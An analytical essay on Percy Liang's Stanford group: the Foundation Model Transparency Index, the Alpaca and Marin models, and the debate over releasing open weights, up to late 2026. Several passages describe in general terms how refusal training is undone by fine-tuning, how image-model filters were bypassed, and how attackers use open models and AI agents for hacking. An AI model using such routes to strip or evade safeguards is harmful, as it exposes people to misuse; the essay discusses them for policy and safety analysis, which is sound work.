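Most developers kept their training data secret, so HELM's researchers could do little to check whether it contained the test questions. The companies also kept quiet about how much computing power they used, who labelled their data and what customers did with the models. In October 2023 the Stanford centre began grading them on how much of this they disclosed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) set 100 yes-or-no questions, called *indicators*, and gave each of ten companies one point for every question that its public documents answered. Liang is a co-author of all three editions.

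The indicators fall into three groups. The first covers the data, labour and computing power used to build the model. The second covers the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and safeguards. The third covers how the company distributes the model, what rules it sets for users, and what it reveals about the model's effects on society. The researchers judge each company on one flagship model, which for OpenAI in 2023 was GPT-4.

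The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company gets the point for evaluating risks if it tests its model before release and publishes the results on release, even if they are bad. In the latest edition, IBM scored 95 and Anthropic 46, but this doesn't mean IBM's model is safer.

Disclosure still matters for safety because outsiders can't check a company's risk tests without seeing them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) met the standard for evaluating risks. Only IBM published enough code and prompts for others to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

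### How a company earns a point

One indicator in the 2025 edition asks how much computing a developer used for its model's final training run. To earn the point, the developer has to give a number to at least one significant figure and explain how it measured or estimated it. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* contains this calculation, in which a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor:

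$$832{,}102 \text{ GPU-hours} \times 6.8 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations per GPU-hour} \approx 5.66 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}.$$

Two researchers score each answer independently and discuss any disagreement. They gave IBM the point, although IBM's number was for Granite 3.0 rather than its flagship model, Granite 3.3. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists "Not disclosed" for the same question, so OpenAI did not get the point.

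Vague answers don't earn points either. When asked how it acquired its training data, OpenAI mentioned public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. The researchers gave it no point because they couldn't tell exactly which methods OpenAI meant. IBM listed four methods and earned the point.

A company can also earn points by stating that it doesn't do something. IBM earned three points by saying that it had acquired no new human-generated data, one each for the sources of such data, the instructions given to workers and the workers' conditions. The statement is useful, but it earned three times as many points as the computing estimate, which must have taken more work.

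### The three editions

| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Highest | Lowest | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, 85 | Adept, 33 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 each | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

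BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow shared a score because they jointly developed StarCoder, a model for writing computer code. No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December 2026.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same indicators as the 2023 edition, so the 21-point rise between them didn't come from easier questions. But instead of searching for public documents themselves, as they had in 2023, the researchers asked companies to write reports, which could include previously unpublished facts.

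The researchers judged the Israeli company AI21 Labs on the same model, Jurassic-2, in both years, and its score rose from 25 to 75. OpenAI, which they judged on GPT-4 both times, gained one point. The difference was mostly in how much each company was willing to disclose. Across all 14 companies, new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score.

Some of the remaining rise may reflect information that the researchers overlooked in 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 4, repeat their searches on six companies, including Anthropic. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that they had missed, and for eight it missed information that they had found. The 2023 searches, which had no such check, probably missed information too.

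### How much disclosure really fell

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the index's latest edition as evidence of a decline, while noting that the criteria had changed. The average score fell by 17 points, mostly because different companies took part. The five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by six points, from about 55 to 49.

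The table shows those nine, along with whether each company's flagship model was open-weight in the last two editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Weights, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | Closed, then open |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Closed, then open |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Closed |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Closed |
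| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Closed |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Closed |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Open |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | Open, then closed |

Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and nine were unchanged. Many became stricter. Previously, a company could get a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Some indicators became easier, though. A company now has to name only its five largest sources of data, and it can earn the point for energy use by explaining that its cloud provider won't tell it the amount.

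Scores also depend on who writes the report. In 2025, companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, while companies whose reports were written by the researchers averaged 25. Part of that gap must come from facts that only a company knows, such as how it organises its staff. But companies that don't want to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Mistral's score fell 37 points between 2024 and 2025, and the fall has several possible causes, because Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from an open model to a closed one.

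The best evidence of a real decline in transparency is a company withholding a fact it used to disclose. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Meta had said it used 16,000 chips to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours, and it published no technical report.

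So disclosure got worse at some important companies, and the new test probably doesn't explain all of the fall in Meta's and OpenAI's scores. But the 17-point drop is a poor measure of how much worse disclosure got. The fairest comparison would use only the nine unchanged indicators, which are too few to tell us much about an industry.

### Whether the index favours open developers

Liang's group supports open models, so one might suspect that it designed the index to favour them, and the 2023 averages fitted that suspicion. The three open developers averaged 53% on questions about data, labour and computing, while the closed ones averaged 9%. The gap was much smaller on questions about distribution and use, where open developers averaged 49% and closed ones 43%.

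The gap between open and closed developers has since become less clear. In 2024 the median open developer scored 5.5 points more than the median closed one. Adept, which scored lowest that year, had an open-weight flagship model, although Wan and colleagues later wrote that a closed developer had come last in every edition. In 2025 open developers averaged 50 points and closed ones 35, but the median was higher for closed developers, at 37 points compared with 32. IBM's score of 95 accounts for much of the difference in the averages.

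Selling to businesses may explain high scores better than openness does. IBM and AI21 Labs, the two open developers with high scores, sell mainly to other companies, which may want to know about a model's data and risks before building on it. Writer also sells to businesses, and came second overall with a closed model. Among the nine companies with consumer products, the open developers averaged about 30 and the closed ones 28. These groups are tiny, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact averages, but they give little reason to think that releasing a model's weights makes a company much more transparent about anything else.

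The results for companies that changed their approach are also inconclusive. IBM's score rose by 31 points when its flagship became an open model, but AI21 Labs' score fell by nine points when it made the same change.

The scoring rules give open developers only a small advantage. The 2025 edition has one indicator for releasing weights and another for releasing the code needed to train and run the model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the best-known open developers that year, all finished in the bottom half.

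### EleutherAI's criticism

The sharpest early criticism came from people who build open models, who thought the index was biased against them. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues made this argument in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), published on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that makes open language models. They had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the ten models scored in 2023, or belonged to institutions that had, so they had a stake in its score but also knew its documentation well.

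They argued that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Many questions concern terms of service, appeals by banned users or the handling of customers' data. These questions are reasonable for OpenAI but make little sense for a research project that releases a model for anyone to download. Such a project can't, for example, count its users without monitoring them. EleutherAI found more than ten questions that didn't apply to BLOOM-Z. It also calculated that a project could publish its data, weights and evaluation methods, the things researchers care about most, and still score as low as 30.

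GPT-4 scored 48. OpenAI had deliberately withheld the model's size, data and training method, but GPT-4 still got half the points for methods and basic facts about the model. EleutherAI thought a transparency index designed for researchers should give GPT-4 zero.

The critics also alleged factual mistakes. The researchers had marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, though its paper included this information. After correcting such errors, EleutherAI gave the model a score of 85. The later experiment with the AI agent makes this complaint more believable, since it showed how easily people can miss disclosed information when they search by hand.

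The index team replied to some of these points before the critics published. They said that releasing a model's weights could help a developer earn points on six indicators. EleutherAI checked and found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. The team also said they would give points to a developer that stated it didn't store or sell users' data. EleutherAI thought it unfair to penalise researchers for failing to deny something they obviously weren't doing. I think the critics had the stronger argument on both points.

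Their other main worry was that companies would write more without revealing more. They called the index "mostly pay-to-win", because a large company can hire people to write an answer to every question and a small research group can't. Later results partly support them. Wan and colleagues report that almost all of IBM's answers in 2025 copied the format of the examples they had supplied. But IBM's answers also contained facts that its competitors kept secret, such as an estimate that its model cost $10 million to build. And two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored far higher than Google, Meta and Amazon, which are much richer.

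IBM may have had less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI, which is a better objection to comparing them. Google argues that its computing totals, combined with facts about a model's design and data, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. A company with a $10 million model has fewer valuable secrets of this kind. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, since OpenAI refused to name its computing provider in 2025 even though it had already published the name.

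The 2025 edition addressed several of the complaints. Wan and colleagues left out non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of companies. They required code and prompts before calling an evaluation reproducible, and Nathan Lambert, the lead author of the critique, reviewed the new indicators. As EleutherAI had asked, they also reported how much their talks with companies had changed the scores, which rose by almost ten points on average. The critique may have prompted some of these changes, but Wan and colleagues attribute others, including the new rule about cloud providers, partly to the talks with companies.

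### What the index changed

The index's best-documented effect is the new information that companies disclosed in 2024. In reports written at the researchers' request, companies revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. AI21 Labs published its first model card, a standard summary of a model's properties, for Jurassic-2. Writer disclosed that building its model had released 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and six companies gave new information about how much computing they used. The published reports label each answer as new or not. For example, Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) marks the size of IBM's training data as old information, so that disclosure should not be credited to the index.

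That influence was fragile. AI21 Labs also disclosed its computing, energy use and emissions in 2024, then withheld all three for its next model. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers can still include a reluctant company in the index, but they can't make it disclose anything new.

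The evidence of influence on legislation is much weaker. Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 edition was incorporated into the transparency rules of the EU AI Act and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. They are describing the effect of their own work, and similar ideas were already common. European legislators were preparing to negotiate rules for transparent AI in June 2023, four months before the first edition. A statement from the people who drafted the rules, or a citation in their working papers, would be better evidence.

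The Act has also influenced the index. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues designed some of their 2025 indicators to match the official template for that summary. If scores on those indicators rise in a later edition, the law will be the main reason.

### Bommasani's work on policy

Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, had a more direct part in making policy as one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information they document, but can't require this under the Act. Bommasani's authorship doesn't show which passages he wrote, or whether the other 12 experts would have written much the same text without him.

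Companies that had signed the code scored 11 points higher on the 2025 index than those that hadn't. The code came out midway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues don't think it had changed how much companies disclosed. Without IBM, a signatory, the gap shrinks to about four points.

Bommasani was also the first-named author of the 2025 California report on frontier AI policy, and Liang and Fei-Fei Li were among his co-authors. California then passed a law requiring transparency about the risks of the most advanced models. The timing suggests that the report may have influenced the law, but judging how much would require the law's drafting history. In both cases governments drew on the expertise of people at the centre, which is different from adopting the index.

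### Partners and money

Researchers from Stanford, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy created the index. An advisory board that includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan comments on its design. The 2025 paper's acknowledgements list many people but no funder.

Wan and colleagues are unusually open about possible conflicts of interest. The centre and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and with IBM, which ranked first in the index. Liang was a consultant to Microsoft until May 2023 and co-founded Together AI, which runs open models for customers. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Wan and colleagues say the industry partnerships didn't affect the results. Readers can check this to some extent, because the centre publishes every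 answer with the reason for its score.

Open Philanthropy did not give Liang a grant for the index, though its broader 2021 grant may have covered some of his time on the first two editions.

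## The group's open models and its case for openness

Liang's group also trains its own models and publishes how it made them. An *open-source model* here means one released with its weights, its training code, and either its data or enough detail to rebuild the data. Most models called open meet only part of this standard. In Air Street Press' *Percy Liang on truly open AI*, Liang classed Llama 3 and Mixtral as open-weight only, because their developers had not fully described the data and the code that processed it.

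### Alpaca

In early 2023, companies owned the best models for following instructions, and academics had nothing comparable that they could inspect. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described a cheap substitute. Liang was one of its eight authors.

The group started with 175 human-written instructions and answers. They gave examples from this set to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and asked it for more, which produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Then they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, on the results, which took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. The total of under $600 leaves out most of the expense, because Meta had already trained LLaMA and OpenAI had already trained its model to follow instructions.

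Five of the students compared answers from the two models without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be from 43% to 58%. The judges had also built Alpaca. Alpaca made up facts more readily than the OpenAI model. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974.

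Taori and colleagues published the training recipe and data, and asked Meta for guidance about releasing the weights. They admitted that the recipe would show everyone, including malicious people, that such a model was easy to make. But they argued that the recipe was so simple that publishing the data, code and weights would add little further risk. This argument covers only the risk added after the team had disclosed the recipe, so it leaves the risk of the whole release largely unaddressed.

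The team also put a public demo online, with a filter for harmful content and a watermark to help others recognise the model's text. They later took the demo down because hosting it was expensive and the filter was inadequate, but they could not withdraw the recipe or the data, which other people already had. They had forbidden commercial use, partly because they had not designed adequate safety measures, but had no practical way to enforce the ban. Meta had restricted LLaMA to approved researchers, and its weights had leaked within weeks.

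Alpaca attracted attention because it arrived amid a rush of other developments. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* lists it alongside that weekend's other news, including someone running LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, at ten seconds per token. In a LessWrong discussion of *Alpaca*, a commenter quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, as saying that people didn't realise how much it mattered that Stanford had trained Alpaca so cheaply on a closed model's outputs. He had a point, because a company can keep its weights secret and still lose some of the value of what it spent on training to anyone who can buy enough of the model's answers.

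### Marin

Liang created Marin, a much bigger project that began in 2024. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes it as an "open lab" that shares the whole scientific process behind a model. The team documents its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time, and invites outsiders to join in.

Marin's published record of its mistakes is probably the most unusual part of its openness. According to Marin, training a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025 went badly at first, with sudden jumps in the loss. Several fixes failed. After 2.7 trillion tokens, the team switched to a network design with an extra step that keeps some internal values from growing too large, and training settled down. On most days one person kept the run going, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Small teams can learn from that record because a finished model doesn't show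 which fixes its developers tried and abandoned.

Marin joined Open Athena, a non-profit, in the summer of 2025. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that its full-time staff then grew from one to ten, so the recent models are only partly the work of Liang's Stanford group. The newer ones are *mixtures of experts*, which use a small part of the network for each token. A standard estimate of the computation needed for training is

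$$C \approx 6 N D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters used per token and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Snowball (October 2026) | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Largest run (begun August 2026) | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

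The largest run needs more than four times the computation IBM reported for Granite 3.0. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the computing power to a gift from the foundation of Lori Huang and Jen-Hsun Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia. Pretraining was due to end on December 1, 2026.

The team published a prediction of this model's loss on a standard test of how well it predicts text. It had done the same for an earlier model with 129 billion parameters, whose loss came within 1% of the prediction. Reliable forecasts help people decide whether an expensive training run is worthwhile. They are less useful for anticipating dangerous skills, because loss is an average over ordinary text and could improve slightly while a particular skill improved a great deal.

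Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts the project's Snowball model nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. He attributes part of this gap to a shortage of public data for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Other new laboratories buy private datasets for this, but an open-source project can't do so without giving up its openness. Snowball still beat the older Marin 32B on the tests the team had used to launch that model, with about a tenth of the computation.

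### From shared norms to marginal risk

Liang was more cautious about release before his group had published any models like these. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (May 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues objected to each developer setting its own release policy, because one developer could do serious harm by releasing something dangerous and nobody could tell what later models would be able to do. They recommended releasing models in stages, first to trusted colleagues, then to researchers who applied for access, and to the public only after time for study and a safety check.

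They also proposed a review board. A researcher who wanted access to a model would submit a short proposal with a plan for managing the risks, and at least three reviewers, including one from the developer, would assess it. The developer could overrule the board but would have to do so openly. Liang and colleagues expected shared norms to emerge from many such decisions. They warned that even if releasing every model publicly was acceptable in 2022, "it may not be in the future".

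Ten months later, the Alpaca team weighed the risks of its release and described no outside review. In June 2023, Liang, Bommasani and three colleagues wrote to the NTIA, the US agency studying how to hold AI developers accountable. In the letter, published by Stanford HAI (2023), they supported open-source models but wanted guardrails. They said the government should require open developers to test their models publicly before release, enforce existing consumer law on products built with the models, and strengthen the defenses of likely targets of misuse, such as social media platforms and software.

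By December 2023 the group had shifted its focus to how much open models add to existing dangers. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) found little good evidence of added risk for most kinds of misuse. They warned against rules that open developers can't follow. If a law makes developers liable for whatever users do, a company that serves its model online can at least watch for abuse and block people, but a company that has published the weights can't. Rules requiring watermarks raise the same problem, because users can remove the watermarks by modifying the model.

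*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a general framework. Liang and 20 others recommended the framework to the NTIA in a letter published by Stanford HAI (2024). They wrote that substantive requirements for developers should rest on substantial empirical evidence.

The burden of proof had therefore shifted between 2022, when uncertainty about future models was a reason to go slowly, and 2024, when the lack of evidence was a reason to hold back on rules. The two positions are partly compatible, since the first concerned voluntary norms and the second law. But nobody had created a substitute for the 2022 safeguards in the meantime, or at least not one that the 2024 letter relied on.

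The jointly written papers are an imperfect guide to Liang's own views. Kapoor and Bommasani led the 2024 paper, and its 25 authors included people at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Liang went further than the 2024 paper did in the Air Street Press interview, where he denied any trade-off between openness and safety and called openness "essential for safety". The 2022 article, which listed him as first author, had described a tension between the benefits and risks of release. The 2024 paper also found considerable added risk in one area, sexual images of real people made without their consent, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that there is no trade-off. Liang did accept in the interview that open models can be misused and that the evidence might change.

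### Liang's stake in open models

Liang had a commercial reason to favour open models by the time of the later papers. Since July 2022 he has been a co-founder of Together AI, which sells computing services for running and adapting open models. Together AI's *The frontier is open* says the founders started the company because open-source AI needed a new kind of cloud. Rules that discouraged developers from releasing model weights would probably hurt its business.

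| Document | Date | Disclosure of Liang's role at Together AI |
|---|---|---|
| First letter to the NTIA | June 2023 | None, only Stanford titles |
| First transparency index | October 2023 | Yes |
| Brief on governing open models | December 2023 | None, only Stanford titles |
| Paper on open models | February 2024 | None in the affiliations or acknowledgements |
| Second letter to the NTIA | March 2024 | None, signed in a personal capacity |
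| Third transparency index | December 2025 | Yes |

Together AI lists Liang as a founder on its website, and the biography for his April 2026 talk, *Marin* (Liang, 2026), names both Together AI and a newer company, Simile AI. But the documents advising governments did not mention his role in Together AI. The first letter to the NTIA even recommended academics for their "neutral science divorced from commercial interests". The December brief twice named Together AI as an example of an open developer, once in a passage arguing that companies that publish their training data face unfair legal risk.

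This doesn't make the arguments wrong, and most of them came from co-authors as well. But an official reading the brief would still have wanted to know about it, and "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" had included such a disclosure in a single line two months earlier.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues judge marginal risk against closed models as well as older tools such as web search. For example, a model that provides facts about a virus adds little marginal risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. They break the assessment into six steps, adapted from how computer security experts analyse threats. They work through two cases, and the table gives their answers for one of them, the use of open models to find software flaws automatically.

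| Step | Answer in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals, small groups or governments use models to find flaws they can attack |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have free tools for this, and need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them |
| 3. Existing defences | Layers of security, bug bounties, and defenders running the same tools first |
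| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model, and closed models are hard to police because looking for flaws is often legitimate |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Models help defenders too, for example by extending a popular Google tool that tests programs automatically |
| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, spend money on using them, and don't lose their advantage as models improve |

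They concluded that the marginal risk was low. To illustrate, they gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the same piece of real code, and both found the same kind of flaw in it. One example can't establish much, but it shows why the comparison with closed models matters, since withholding Llama 2 doesn't stop an attacker who can get the same answer from ChatGPT.

The framework doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models made the problem of sexual images of real people considerably worse. Anyone can fine-tune an image model on photographs of one person and run it on a laptop, the tools are much easier to use than Photoshop, and the models are already on too many computers to withdraw.

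They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found only one complete. That study, of child sexual abuse material, did find marginal risk. They added that the other six were not necessarily flawed. Readers who see the evidence of marginal risk summarized as weak can easily mistake a lack of good studies for good evidence of safety.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework doesn't compare the risks of a release with its benefits, so it can't be used to decide whether to release a model. They also acknowledged that it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of. In a footnote, they set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over as speculative. Those scenarios are a main concern of the safety funders who supported Liang's group, so even an analysis that completed all six steps perfectly would omit some of the risks that concern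 those funders.

### What open models offer

The best-supported benefit of openness is outside research. Kapoor and colleagues list work that depended on open weights, including a method for finding strings of text that attack open models and also work on closed ones. Another study on their list, co-written by Liang's former student Jacob Steinhardt, traces how GPT-2 carries out a simple language task internally. Researchers also need a model that stays the same. When a company retires a model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it, which is one reason HELM's older tests may stop working.

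Researchers need a model's training data as well as its weights to learn whether it picked up a prejudice from that data or had seen the test questions. In the interview, Liang cited a study of 30 language models in which only nine had enough public information to judge whether their test scores were meaningful. Unlike most open-weight models, Marin addresses this problem directly.

Privacy is a more practical benefit. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and adapt it to its patients' records without sending those records to another company. Open models can also help competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices, an expense a small company can avoid by building on Meta's work. But they expect little effect on the concentrated market for chips. The second letter to the NTIA also concedes that although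 open models are easier to customise, most people build on the same few, which limits variety.

The argument that openness allows outside scrutiny has weakened a little since 2023, because open developers no longer consistently score higher than closed ones on the transparency index. People can look for flaws in a model they can download, but they can't learn from the download how the developer made the model or what its users do with it.

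Liang also pointed out that testers often break the safety controls on closed models within hours, so closed models offer less protection than they appear to. The controls still have some use, because a company can fix a known weakness, suspend an account or take a model offline.

### The case against releasing weights

A developer can't recall a model's weights once people have copied them, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model after release, it can still limit the damage. This difference matters most when testers are poor at finding dangerous abilities in advance, and Liang's own 2021 report explained that they are, because nobody can try every prompt.

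Safeguards on open models are also easy to remove. Stability AI put a filter on its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, and users got around it because they had the weights. A small amount of fine-tuning can undo the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. Closed models have a similar weakness if the company sells fine-tuning, but the company can inspect the training data and refuse the job.

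In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argued that some models would soon be capable enough for these problems to outweigh the benefits. Their concerns included disinformation, fraudulent emails and attacks on critical infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues criticised their discussion of cyberattacks because it didn't identify the attackers, describe how common such attacks already were, or give evidence that open models had contributed to any. This criticism is fair for a claim about 2023 but weaker against a forecast, because there can't yet be evidence of harm from a model that doesn't exist. If regulators wait for that evidence, the model's weights will already be public by the time they have it.

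The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended that the government get better at predicting when highly capable models will appear and stop the weights of high-risk ones from becoming widely available. Both this approach and a decision to release weights depend on forecasts that may be wrong.

Small marginal risks can also add up over a series of releases, as with Cybench and BountyBench. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of some harm by a fraction $\delta$ over the models already available. After $n$ releases the risk is

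$$R_n = R_0 (1 + \delta)^n.$$

If each release raises the risk by 3%, which might be too little to measure, 24 releases double it. Developers could track the total increase by agreeing on a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines but don't require a fixed one.

Liang replied to people with the most catastrophic expectations that they shouldn't build models at all. Many people hold a view in between. They might accept a powerful model that runs under supervision and can be switched off, but object to publishing the same model permanently. The 2022 article described such an option, saying that a developer could let researchers work with the full weights on computers it controls, which would preserve much of the research benefit without giving everyone a copy. But researchers would then need the developer's permission,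 which a company might not grant to a critic.

Another reply is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model never learns it. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Restoring knowledge that was never learned takes more skill and money, because someone has to find suitable material and train the model on it. If filtering works well enough, a developer could publish a model's weights without its most dangerous abilities.

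### What happened by late 2026

By December 2026, open models were closer to closed ones than much of the argument in 2024 had assumed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from general test scores that the best open-weight model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI (October 2026) found a larger gap for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

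These estimates give some support to both sides. Keeping a model closed now gives defenders about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar hacking skills. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, so restricting the strongest models is worthwhile. But it is still a short time, and the sixth step's assumption that defenders keep better tools depends on their using that time.

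Attackers have begun to make serious use of open models. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new types of attack, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

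The fourth answer in the table is therefore out of date for cyberattacks in general. In 2024 nobody could point to attackers who had successfully used open models to find flaws, but by 2026 a national agency was describing open models as part of a wave of attacks. The size of the marginal risk is still unclear, because some of the attackers used resold access instead, and others might have switched to it without open models. To estimate it, investigators would need to know what share of the attacks used each kind of model and how much more the resold access cost. The agency's view that ordinary precautions work supports the fifth answer, that defence is feasible. But many organisations don't take those precautions, and cheaper attacks make more of them worth attacking.

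Moonshot filtered material about cyberattacks out of the training data for its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the version that anyone can download is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

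Hacking knowledge may be especially hard to remove by filtering training data. A model that is good at programming has learned most of what it needs to find mistakes in programs, and developers don't want to give up that programming ability. The filtered material is also easy to find, since organisers of security competitions publish detailed solutions, as they did for the tasks in Cybench. Filtering might work better for a subject such as dangerous viruses, where the knowledge is more specialised and less useful for ordinary work. Moonshot's result shows that a developer can filter its data and still release a competitive model, but not whether filtering works better for such subjects.

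### How much the group's releases contributed

The group's own models probably had very little to do with the attacks of 2026. An attacker who can download Kimi K3.1 Pro has no reason to choose Alpaca, which is more than three years old, or Snowball, which is many months behind similar open models. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (2026), which runs from LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, includes neither Alpaca nor any Marin model. He mentions Marin elsewhere as an example of a project that releases its data and code.

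Alpaca's indirect influence was greater, because it showed many people that they could cheaply copy some of a strong model's behaviour. But the method for generating its training data already existed, and Taori and colleagues named three other open projects working on similar models. Someone else would very likely have demonstrated the same thing within weeks or months.

Marin is harder to judge because its team publishes faster training methods and ways of predicting results, which can help any developer, including one that builds more dangerous models. Its best mixture-of-experts recipe trained about 3.6 times as fast in practice as the team's earlier method. Leading companies probably gain little from this work because they have far larger research staffs, but a small laboratory with a lot of computing power might gain more.

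The group's arguments may have had more effect than its models, because its members wrote to officials in Washington while those officials were deciding whether to restrict open weights. The group's influence still has limits, since Moonshot and the other Chinese companies that make the strongest open models were unlikely to base their decisions on a letter to a US agency.

There is no clear sign that Open Philanthropy's money paid for any of this work. Taori and colleagues thanked two Stanford organisations for supporting Alpaca. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged Schmidt Futures, the McGovern Foundation and a Stanford grant programme. Marin's recent support came from Open Athena and donated computing power.

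Marin could also help answer the question that Moonshot's filtering left open. Because its data and code are public, researchers can remove a subject from the data, train the model again and measure what it can still do. They could then try to teach it the subject and record how much effort that takes. Nobody can run this experiment properly with only a model's weights.
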